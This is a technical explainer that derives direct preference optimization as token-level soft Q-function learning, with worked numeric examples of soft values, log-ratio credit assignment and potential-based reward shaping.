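# Direct Preference Optimization as Token-Level Q-Function Learning: The Soft Bellman Derivation

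## What are DPO, the reference model and the token-level decision process?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) tunes a language model to human preferences. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, and in each pair a person, or sometimes another model, has picked the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard technique for such data. RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function.

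The 2023 derivation treats an entire response as one choice, but a language model writes a response by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss for this token-by-token process using the Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning. Both derivations start from the same model of human preferences and the same penalty for drifting from a reference model.

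### Preferences as probabilities

A pretrained language model predicts how a text is likely to continue, which is not the same as answering a question well. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample two responses to a prompt x from the SFT model and ask a labeller which is better. The preferred response is usually written y_w and the rejected one y_l.

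Comparisons have a practical advantage over scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings on an absolute scale. Even comparisons are noisy. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

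So a theory of preferences has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It assigns each response a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and assumes that

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Suppose response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1. Labellers then prefer A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Add 10 to both rewards and the probability is still 0.73, because only the difference counts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

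As the difference in reward between two responses grows, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that labellers will prefer the better one with a probability approaching 1. Human labellers make some mistakes even when the better response is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that labellers choose at random 10% of the time. The standard DPO loss has no such correction.

### The reference model and its penalty

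In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the labellers' choices. They then tune the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol π, to maximise

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses the policy generates. The right-hand term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model π_ref assign every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

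The reference model is usually the frozen SFT model, and the tuned model starts as a copy of it. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalizing the tuned model when it diverges from the reference. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference can get high scores for text no person would like. The penalty also encourages varied output. In their experiments on writing style, they asked labellers to judge only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

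Values of β vary widely. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports 0.05 as the normal setting for its RLHF runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, where the policy can be held less closely to the reference model. The 2023 DPO paper tried values from 0.05 to 5 on one task.

Sometimes no SFT model is available because the preference data came from somebody else's model. Rafailov and colleagues recommended making a reference in that case by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. They did this for a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues, starting from the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. This choice of reference helps explain why the likelihood of preferred responses falls during DPO training.

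### DPO derived for whole responses

Fix a prompt x and treat each complete response y as a single action. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a problem a contextual bandit: the policy makes one choice, collects one reward, and nothing follows. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, π* takes the reference model's distribution and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

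r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression into the penalised objective. The reference terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)).

Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique maximizer. This argument assumes that π can be any distribution over responses. A real network, with a fixed architecture and limited data, may only come close to the optimum.

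The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The GPT-2 model of Ziegler and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even their 24-token continuations came in more than 10^112 varieties. The trick of DPO is to avoid computing Z(x) at all. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for any two responses to the same prompt. Substitute the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry model and the normaliser drops out:

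p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] ).

To see the cancellation in a small example, suppose that β = 1, that A and B from above are the only possible responses, and that the reference model favours B.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Reward | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal probability | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Scaled log ratio, β log(π*/π_ref) | 0.643 | −0.357 |

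Here Z(x) is 3.886 and its logarithm is 1.357. Each scaled log ratio equals the reward minus 1.357, so the two ratios still differ by exactly 1 and the preference probability is still 0.73. Labellers prefer A, but the optimal policy writes B slightly more often because the penalty keeps it close to a reference model that favours B. The optimal policy would write A more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1 and 29% of the time with β = 5.

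What remains is to replace the unknown π* with a trainable model π_θ and fit it to the labellers' choices by maximum likelihood. This gives the DPO loss, an average over the preference pairs in the dataset D:

L(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The penalty is no longer a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it enters through the reference model inside the log ratios. Training needs only four log-probabilities per pair, with no samples from the model and no separate reward model. The quantity β log [π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] replaces the reward and is called the implicit reward.

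At the start of training the tuned model equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. A gradient step pushes log π_θ(y_w|x) up and log π_θ(y_l|x) down, with a weight equal to β times the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little to the gradient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this weight is the same for every token in a response. In a rejected summary with one wrong number, that number gets the same downward coefficient as every other token. Any difference in how the tuned model treats individual tokens has to come from the combined effect of many pairs.

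Fitting an implicit reward instead of a separate reward function loses no generality, according to a theorem in the 2023 paper. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Among reward functions that are equivalent in this way, DPO's parameterisation gives the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

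Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads to the next state, and a reward for each step. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) describe writing a response in these terms as follows.

A state s is a prefix, which consists of the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. An action a is the next token, chosen from the model's fixed vocabulary. The transition deterministically appends the token to the prefix. The process starts at a prompt and stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, after which there are no more rewards. Because prefixes only grow, the process can never return to an earlier state, and the possible responses to a prompt form a tree.

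For example, if the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", that text is the initial state. If the model picks the token "Canberra", the state becomes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If it then picks the end-of-sequence token, the episode ends after two actions. If it had picked "Sydney" instead, it would have entered a separate branch, from which no later token leads back.

This description was in use before anyone applied it to DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* defines states and actions the same way for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most RLHF work relied on. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a maximum length and makes the end-of-sequence token absorbing, so the process stays where it is once that token appears. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which came out in the same month as *From r to Q*, also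 takes prefixes as states and tokens as actions. It derives a new loss from them, whereas *From r to Q* recovers the DPO loss.

Many reinforcement learning problems discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. RLHF for language models typically does not; Ziegler and colleagues set γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the hundredth token of a response would shrink to about 0.003% of its size when discounted back to the first token, which makes little sense when a reader judges the finished text.

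Preferences then need restating, because rewards now attach to tokens. Write r(s_t, a_t) for the reward of choosing token a_t at prefix s_t. The token-level Bradley–Terry model adds up the rewards along each response and compares the totals:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( Σ_t r(s_t^w, a_t^w) − Σ_t r(s_t^l, a_t^l) ).

If the three tokens of one response have rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 2, and the two tokens of another have rewards of 0 and 1, the totals are 2 and 1, and the probability that the first is preferred is again 0.73. This probability would be the same if the first response's entire reward of 2 came on its last token. An outcome-only reward, given once at the end of the response, is therefore a special case of this model.

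The summed form comes from Christiano and colleagues, who used it for one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Their clips generally began in different states, but in the language-model version both responses must start from the same prompt and run to the end. DPO requires the shared prompt so that the prompt-dependent term cancels.

### Where the two accounts disagree

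PPO uses this token-level process. The reward model scores only the complete response, so the score is usually given at the last token, while the KL penalty applies to every token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Each token before the last receives a reward of −β log [π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)], and the last token receives the same kind of term plus r(x, y). PPO also trains a value model, a second network that estimates the remaining reward from any prefix. Wang and colleagues therefore count four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model.

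DPO is an alternative to a standard method that optimises token by token, but its original derivation covers only whole responses, with no prefixes or value model. The 2024 paper was written to remove this mismatch.

Despite this mismatch, the two methods would reach the same model if both reached their optimum for the same reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, and the per-token penalties in PPO add up to the whole-response penalty in the objective above. The whole-response derivation does not show what each term in that sum means by itself.

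The bandit formula gives the wrong answer when applied to single tokens. Under an outcome-only reward, every token except the last has a reward of zero. Multiplying each token's reference probability by exp(r(s, a)/β) and renormalising would therefore leave the reference model's probabilities unchanged at every earlier step. But "Sydney" should become less likely at the step where it is chosen, even though the reward arrives later. How good a token is depends partly on what can follow it, and the soft value accounts for this.

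Rafailov and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a model trained with the unchanged DPO loss encodes the optimal soft Q-function of some token-level reward. If so, the scaled log ratio at each token measures how far that token's soft Q-value is above or below the prefix's soft value.

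## What is a soft value, and why is the best policy an exponential of it?

The soft value of a prefix is the maximum, over policies, of the expected reward minus the KL penalty on the remaining tokens. It is easiest to compute when only one token remains. Repeating that calculation from the last token back to the first extends the result to a whole response.

### One decision

Suppose a model at some prefix must choose one token, and each candidate a has a known worth Q(a). The best policy maximises

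Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Without the penalty, the best policy would pick the token with the highest Q every time. With the penalty, each further bit of probability on a token costs more as the token rises above its reference probability. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one token to another cannot improve the score. This requires that

Q(a) − β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)]

has the same value for every token. Call that common value V and solve for π(a):

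π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp((Q(a) − V)/β).

The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. If one token's Q is higher than another's by β, its ratio to the reference ends up e ≈ 2.72 times larger. Since the probabilities must add up to one, V has to be

V = β log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) = β log E_ref[exp(Q/β)].

The proof that no other policy does better is the one from the whole-response derivation, with a token in place of a response. Substituting Q(a) = V + β log [π*(a)/π_ref(a)] into the objective gives

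Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = V − β KL(π ‖ π*).

As before, the last term is zero only when π = π*, so V is the best policy's score. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) states the same identity as a lemma, taken from a textbook by Tong Zhang.

Suppose that, for the earlier prompt "The capital of Australia is", "Canberra" has Q = 2 and "Sydney" has Q = 0, and the reference model assigns them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

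| β | V | Optimal probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.949 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.576 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 1.247 | 0.647 |

As β shrinks, V approaches 2, the larger of the two Q-values. As β grows, V approaches 1.2, the average Q under the reference model, and the optimal policy approaches the reference. V is called "soft" because it behaves like a maximum smoothed by β.

The reference probability of a token matters as much as its Q. A policy that always picks token a incurs a penalty of β log(1/π_ref(a)). If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.001 and β is 1, the penalty is 6.9. Suppose the token's Q is 5 higher than that of every alternative. The penalty for always choosing it would exceed the gain in Q, and the optimal policy gives it a probability of about 13%. A token with a reference probability of zero has an infinite penalty, so the optimal policy never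 uses it, however high its Q.

### Working backward from the end of the response

In a real response, the worth of a token depends on what comes after it, so Q is not known in advance. We can compute it by starting from the end of the response. If any token after prefix s would end the response, for instance by bringing it to its maximum length, the worth of token a is just its reward r(s, a), and the one-decision formula gives V*(s).

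Now go back one token. Choosing a at prefix s earns r(s, a) and leads to the longer prefix s′, which is s with a appended. The best score available from s′ is V*(s′), which the previous step has already produced. The worth of a is therefore r(s, a) + V*(s′), and the choice at s is again a single decision with known Q-values. Repeating this up to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′), with V*(s′) = 0 if a ends the response,

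V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s, a)/β),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β).

We can optimise the policy one prefix at a time because the responses form a tree. The policy's choices in one branch don't affect any other, and a higher score within a branch can only help a policy that enters it. V*(s′) already includes the KL penalty for every later token, so the decision at s only needs to account for its own KL penalty.

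Xiong and colleagues work through this recursion for a model that solves maths problems with a code interpreter. They treat a whole turn of reasoning and code as one action and write β as η. For two turns, they solve the second turn for every possible history, then use the resulting value to score the first turn, which they solve the same way. With H turns there are H such solutions, each an exponential reweighting of the reference model, also known as a Gibbs distribution. If the environment's reply is random, the value of the next state must be averaged over possible replies, which causes trouble for DPO.

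The equations are much older than DPO. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) used them to build an algorithm they named soft Q-learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, and credited the proof of the Bellman equation to Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis on maximum causal entropy. Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews this line of work and derives the equations from the rules of probability.

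These earlier versions reward the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and have no reference model. For a single choice among N tokens, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty against a uniform reference give the same best policy, because the KL divergence equals log N minus the entropy. When responses differ in length, the best policies differ too, because the log N term recurs at every token. An entropy bonus alone favours longer responses, since there are more of them to spread over.

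Haarnoja and colleagues also consider processes that never end, which require a discount factor. They apply the equations repeatedly until the values converge, which they prove happens under mild conditions. A response of bounded length needs only one backward pass, but even that is infeasible for a language model because it would have to cover every possible response. The equations define Q* and V* exactly, but learning these values from data is a separate problem.

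### When the reward comes only at the end

For an outcome-only reward, r(s, a) is zero until the last token, so Q*(s, a) is simply V*(s′) for every earlier one. Substituting this into the equation for V* and exponentiating both sides gives

exp(V*(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V*(s′)/β).

The exponentiated value of a prefix is thus an average of the exponentiated values one token later, weighted by the reference model. Each of those is in turn an average of the values one token further on, until the chain reaches complete responses, where the quantity is exp(r(x, y)/β). Hence

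V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s].

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might finish the response from s. At the prompt x, this expectation equals Z(x), so V*(x) = β log Z(x), which is the term that cancels in the whole-response derivation of DPO.

The soft value of a prefix can be much higher than the reference model's average reward from that prefix. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model reaches the correct answer from prefix s in a share p of its attempts. Then V*(s) = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)). With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.54, although the reference model's average reward is only 0.01. The soft value is higher because the optimal policy can steer towards the 1% of completions that succeed and earn nearly the full reward of 1, at a total penalty of β log 100 ≈ 0.46.

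Developers also estimate p to score the intermediate steps of a maths solution, by sampling several completions from each step and recording how many reach the right answer. Xiong and colleagues point out that this amounts to estimating a Q-value without the KL penalty. When the reward is simply right or wrong, V* rises with p, so both measures rank prefixes in the same order. However, estimating V* by sampling from the reference model is unreliable when correct answers are rare. In the example above, ten samples would contain no correct answer about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0 instead of 0.54.

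Levine offers another way to see why the exponential appears, based on conditioning on success. For an outcome-only reward it works as follows. Subtract a constant from all rewards so that none is above zero, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Let the reference model write a response, and keep it with probability exp(r/β). The kept responses then follow π* exactly, and exp(V*(s)/β) is the probability of keeping a response that has got as far as prefix s. By Bayes' rule, the probability of token a at prefix s among the kept responses is

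π_ref(a|s) × (probability of keeping a response that reaches s′) / (probability of keeping a response that reaches s).

This is π_ref(a|s) exp((V*(s′) − V*(s))/β), the same formula as before. The best policy is the reference model with a filter on its finished outputs, and the soft value of a prefix measures how likely an output that starts with it is to pass the filter.

### An example with two tokens

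In a small example, the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The reference model chooses each token with probability 0.5 at every step, and β = 1. The response aa has a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.386, given at its last token, and the other three responses have a reward of 0.

Start with the second token. After the prefix a, Q* is ln 4 for another a and 0 for b. The soft value is

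V*(a) = ln(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916,

and the optimal policy writes a second a with probability 0.5 × 4 / 2.5 = 0.8. After the prefix b, both tokens have a Q* of 0. So V*(b) = ln 1 = 0, and the optimal policy stays at 0.5 for each.

At the first token, neither choice earns anything directly, but Q* is 0.916 for a and 0 for b because of what can follow. This gives

V*(start) = ln(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1) = ln 1.75 ≈ 0.560,

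and the probability of starting with a is 0.5 × 2.5 / 1.75 = 5/7 ≈ 0.714.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives 5/7 × 0.8 = 4/7 for aa and 1/7 for each of the other responses. The whole-response formula gives the same result for aa, since Z is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75 and 0.25 × 4 / 1.75 = 4/7. Levine's filter also gives the same probabilities. After subtracting ln 4 from every reward, it always keeps aa and keeps each of the others with probability 1/4. It therefore keeps a response that begins with a with probability 5/8 and any response with probability 7/16, so the probability that a kept response begins with a is 0.5 × (5/8)/(7/16) = 5/7.

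This problem is small enough that other policies are easy to score, and comparing them shows what the soft value adds. Every policy in the table chooses evenly after the prefix b, except the one that never reaches it.

| Policy | First token is a | Second a after a | Average reward | KL penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| Reweight by immediate reward only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.555 | 0.096 | 0.458 |
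| Reweight by best reachable reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.887 | 0.347 | 0.540 |
| Optimal policy | 0.714 | 0.8 | 0.792 | 0.233 | 0.560 |
| Always write aa | 1 | 1 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |

The optimal policy's score equals V*(start), as it should. Always writing aa earns the full reward and loses all of it to the penalty.

Reweighting by immediate reward mistakenly applies the bandit formula to single tokens and leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged. Reweighting by the best reachable reward overcorrects, because it credits a first a with the full ln 4 even though the policy will write b next a fifth of the time and incur a penalty for favoring a. The soft value of 0.916 accounts for both the chance of b and the penalty. Haarnoja and colleagues make a related point about a common exploration rule that encourages variety at the current step but ignores how much variety later states will allow.

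### Two conventions for Q*

Papers on this subject use the symbol Q* for two different quantities. In the equations above, the reference probability is outside Q*, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 derivation of DPO, put it inside by treating β log π_ref(a|s) as part of the reward for each token. This turns the KL penalty into a plain entropy bonus, so they can use the older equations directly. Levine had already noted that a non-uniform prior over actions can always be absorbed into the reward.

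The conversion is one term:

Q*_inside(s, a) = Q*_outside(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s).

Both conventions give the same V* and π*, because π_ref exp(Q*_outside/β) equals exp(Q*_inside/β). The table gives the formulas and their values for the first token a in the two-token example.

| | Reference term inside Q* | Reference term outside Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Q* | r + β log π_ref + V*(s′) | r + V*(s′) |
| V* | β log Σ exp(Q*/β) | β log Σ π_ref exp(Q*/β) |
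| Q* − V* | β log π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
| Q* for the first a | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| Q* − V* for the first a | −0.336 | 0.357 |

The inside convention suits a language model's output layer, which computes a number called a logit for each token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the softmax first divides the logits by a temperature of β, its formula is the inside version of π* = exp((Q* − V*)/β), and the logits can serve as Q*. This is why Rafailov and colleagues call a language model a Q-function. The logits match Q* only up to a constant at each prefix, because adding the same number to every logit there leaves the probabilities unchanged.

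*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn et al., 2025) presents both versions and prefers the one with the reference term inside when training a network to be Q*, because the trained network can then generate text alone. If the network's logits represent the outside version, generating text also requires the reference model, since the probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(Q*/β). *ShiQ* also divides Q* by β, so that an ordinary softmax at temperature 1 gives the optimal policy.

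The outside convention is more convenient for interpreting a DPO model because its Q* − V* is the scaled log ratio that appears in the DPO loss. The log ratio is positive when the tuned model gives a token a higher probability than the reference does. Under the inside convention, Q* − V* is a scaled log-probability, so it can never be positive. In the example, it is negative for the first a, even though a is the better choice. From here on, Q* follows the outside convention, and the soft advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) equals β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)].

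The difference causes some confusion in the original papers. Rafailov and colleagues define the advantage as Q* − V* and then equate it with the scaled log ratio, which is correct for the outside Q* but not for the Q* they defined. Their appendix also drops the β log π_ref term from the Bellman equation in a proof. The proof still works, because the missing term is the same for the two reward functions it compares. In the whole-response solution, they write exp(r), which is correct only for β = 1, instead of exp(r/β). Xiong and colleagues leave out the factor η in front of the log ratio in two intermediate equations and restore it in the next.

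## Why does the per-token log ratio equal a soft advantage?

The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by an exponential, so taking a logarithm recovers the values inside it. Start from the last of the soft Bellman equations:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β).

Divide both sides by π_ref(a|s), take the logarithm and multiply by β:

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

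The right-hand side is the soft advantage A*(s, a) by definition. The first Bellman equation gives Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′), where s′ is the prefix s with a appended. Substituting it gives

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s) = A*(s, a).

The left side uses only the probabilities that two models assign to one token. The right side is that token's reward plus the change it makes to the soft value. If the token ends the response, V*(s′) is zero.

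In the two-token example, where only the response aa earns a reward (ln 4), the identity gives these numbers:

| Prefix | Next token | Reward | Change in soft value | Scaled log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | a | 0 | ln 2.5 − ln 1.75 | 0.357 |
| start | b | 0 | 0 − ln 1.75 | −0.560 |
| a | a | ln 4 | 0 − ln 2.5 | 0.470 |
| a | b | 0 | 0 − ln 2.5 | −0.916 |
| b | a or b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first a has a reward of 0 but gets credit of 0.357 because choosing it raises the best achievable score from 0.560 to 0.916, and the log ratio measures that change. The second a receives the whole reward of 1.386 but gets credit of only 0.470, because the soft value after the first a already included 0.916 of it. In the response ab, the first token has positive credit, and the b, which forfeits the reward, has credit of −0.916.

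A token's credit is relative to the other tokens available at the same prefix. The optimal probabilities at a prefix add up to 1, so the average of exp(A*/β) under the reference model must be 1. At the first token, the average is 0.5 × 10/7 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 1. The soft advantages at a prefix therefore can't all be positive, however high the prefix's value is.

### Adding up the tokens of a response

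Rearrange the identity to isolate the reward of the token at step t:

r(s_t, a_t) = β log [π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t+1}).

Now add this up over a response of T tokens. The value of each intermediate prefix appears twice, with a minus sign at the step that reaches it and a plus sign at the step that leaves it. Only the first and last values remain:

Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = V*(s_0) − V*(s_T) + Σ_t β log [π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

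The state s_T is a finished response. No reward can follow it, so V*(s_T) = 0, and

total reward = V*(start) + sum of scaled log ratios.

The log ratios for aa are 0.357 and 0.470, which sum to 0.827, or ln 4 − ln 1.75. For each of the other three responses, the log ratios sum to −0.560, or 0 − ln 1.75.

The whole-response derivation gave the same equation with β log Z(x) in place of V*(start), and the two quantities are equal. The token-level version adds an interpretation of each term in the sum.

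### Recovering the DPO loss

The token-level Bradley–Terry model compares the total rewards of two responses. Replace each total with V*(start) plus its log ratios. Both responses begin at the same prompt, so V*(start) is the same number on both sides and cancels:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( Σ_t β log [π*(a_t^w|s_t^w)/π_ref(a_t^w|s_t^w)] − Σ_t β log [π*(a_t^l|s_t^l)/π_ref(a_t^l|s_t^l)] ).

When labellers compare aa with ab, the sums differ by 0.827 + 0.560 ≈ 1.386, so labellers prefer aa with probability 0.8. The rewards, ln 4 and 0, differ by the same amount and so give the same probability.

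Each sum is the scaled log ratio of a whole response. Replacing π* with a trainable π_θ and fitting it to the labels by maximum likelihood gives exactly the 2023 DPO loss. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues described this last step as minimising the KL divergence between the preferences in the dataset and those the policy implies, which is equivalent. Their printed loss still has π* where π_θ belongs, and their summary of the 2023 derivation subtracts Z(x) where it should add β log Z(x), but neither error affects the result. The loss and its gradients are the same, so training is unchanged.

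The cancellation requires both responses to start from the same prompt and to be complete. If labellers compared the unfinished texts a and b in the example, the token-level Bradley–Terry model would give each a 50% chance of being preferred, because neither has received any reward yet. The DPO formula, using the log ratios 0.357 and −0.560, would give a a 71% chance. The difference comes from V*(s_T), which is 0.916 for a and 0 for b.

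It also matters that the values are soft and optimal. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the same prefixes and tokens, but its policy reweights the reference model by exp(Q_ref/β), where Q_ref is the average reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response. Ordinary advantages cancel along a response just as soft ones do. But converting them into log ratios leaves something over:

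A_ref(s, a) = β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + β KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

The two responses pass through different prefixes, so their KL terms differ and stay in the loss. In the two-token example, this policy chooses a as the first token with probability 2/3 instead of the optimal 5/7, and its score is 0.554 instead of 0.560. For aa, its log ratios are 0.288 and 0.470 and its KL terms are 0.059 and 0.223. These four values sum to 1.040, which is ln 4 minus the reference model's average reward of (ln 4)/4. The KL terms give that method direct control over how far the model drifts at each prefix, and they make its loss different from DPO's.

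### What the log ratios leave undetermined

The identity gives Q*(s, a) as the scaled log ratio plus V*(s). V*(s) has the same value for every possible next token after a given prefix, and the log ratios carry no information about it, so they determine Q* only up to a prefix-dependent term.

At the first token of the example, Q* is 0.916 for a and 0 for b. If these values were 5.916 and 5, V* would also rise by 5, and the policy and the log ratios would stay the same. Adding the same constant to all the logits at a prefix likewise leaves the softmax output unchanged. We can therefore tell from a pair of models how much better one token is than another at the same prefix, but not whether one prefix is more promising than another.

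The reward can also vary. Rearranging the identity again gives r(s, a) as the scaled log ratio plus V*(s) − V*(s′). Any numbers assigned to the unfinished prefixes can serve as V*, and the formula then gives a reward function for which the same policy is optimal. Here are three such reward functions for the example.

| | Outcome-only reward | Reward with 1 moved forward | Log ratio as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
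| First a | 0 | 1 | 0.357 |
| First b | 0 | 0 | −0.560 |
| Second a after a | 1.386 | 0.386 | 0.470 |
| Second b after a | 0 | −1 | −0.916 |
| Either token after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for aa | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.827 |
| Total for any other response | 0 | 0 | −0.560 |
| V*(start) | 0.560 | 0.560 | 0 |

The middle column adds 1 to the reward when the first token is *a* and subtracts 1 at the next token. All three columns have the same optimal policy, and in each one *aa* scores 1.386 higher than every other response, so preferences between finished responses cannot distinguish the columns.

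### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this freedom long before DPO, when they added intermediate rewards to speed up learning. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

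Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that is always safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the difference in potential to the reward for each step:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(With a discount factor, the middle term is γΦ(s′).) A bicycle that rides in a circle returns to the potential it started from, so the shaping rewards sum to zero. They proved that this change preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition to the reward can make the optimal policy worse unless one assumes more about the process.

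Their theorem is about ordinary optimal policies, which choose the highest Q. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends it to soft ones, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) has a proof for the case that matches language models, with deterministic steps, a finite length and no discount. With a KL penalty the argument goes as follows. Let Φ be zero for every finished response and work backward. At the last token,

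Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + 0 − Φ(s) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

Subtracting the same number from every Q-value at a prefix lowers the soft value by that number, so V′(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s). One token earlier,

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + V*(s′) − Φ(s′) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s),

and the pattern continues back to the prompt. The difference Q′ − V′ equals Q* − V* everywhere, so the policy is the same. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a counterpart for agents that are still learning. An agent whose Q-values start out higher by the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

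The requirement that Φ be zero at the end matters especially for text, because every prefix has exactly one parent. For any two reward functions r and r′, we can start at the prompt and choose Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + r′(s, a) − r(s, a) at each step, which always satisfies the shaping formula. Rafailov and colleagues define two token rewards as equivalent if some potential connects them, with no condition on finished responses. Taken literally, this definition makes every reward function equivalent to every other. Their theorem does include the condition, by setting V* to zero at terminal states.

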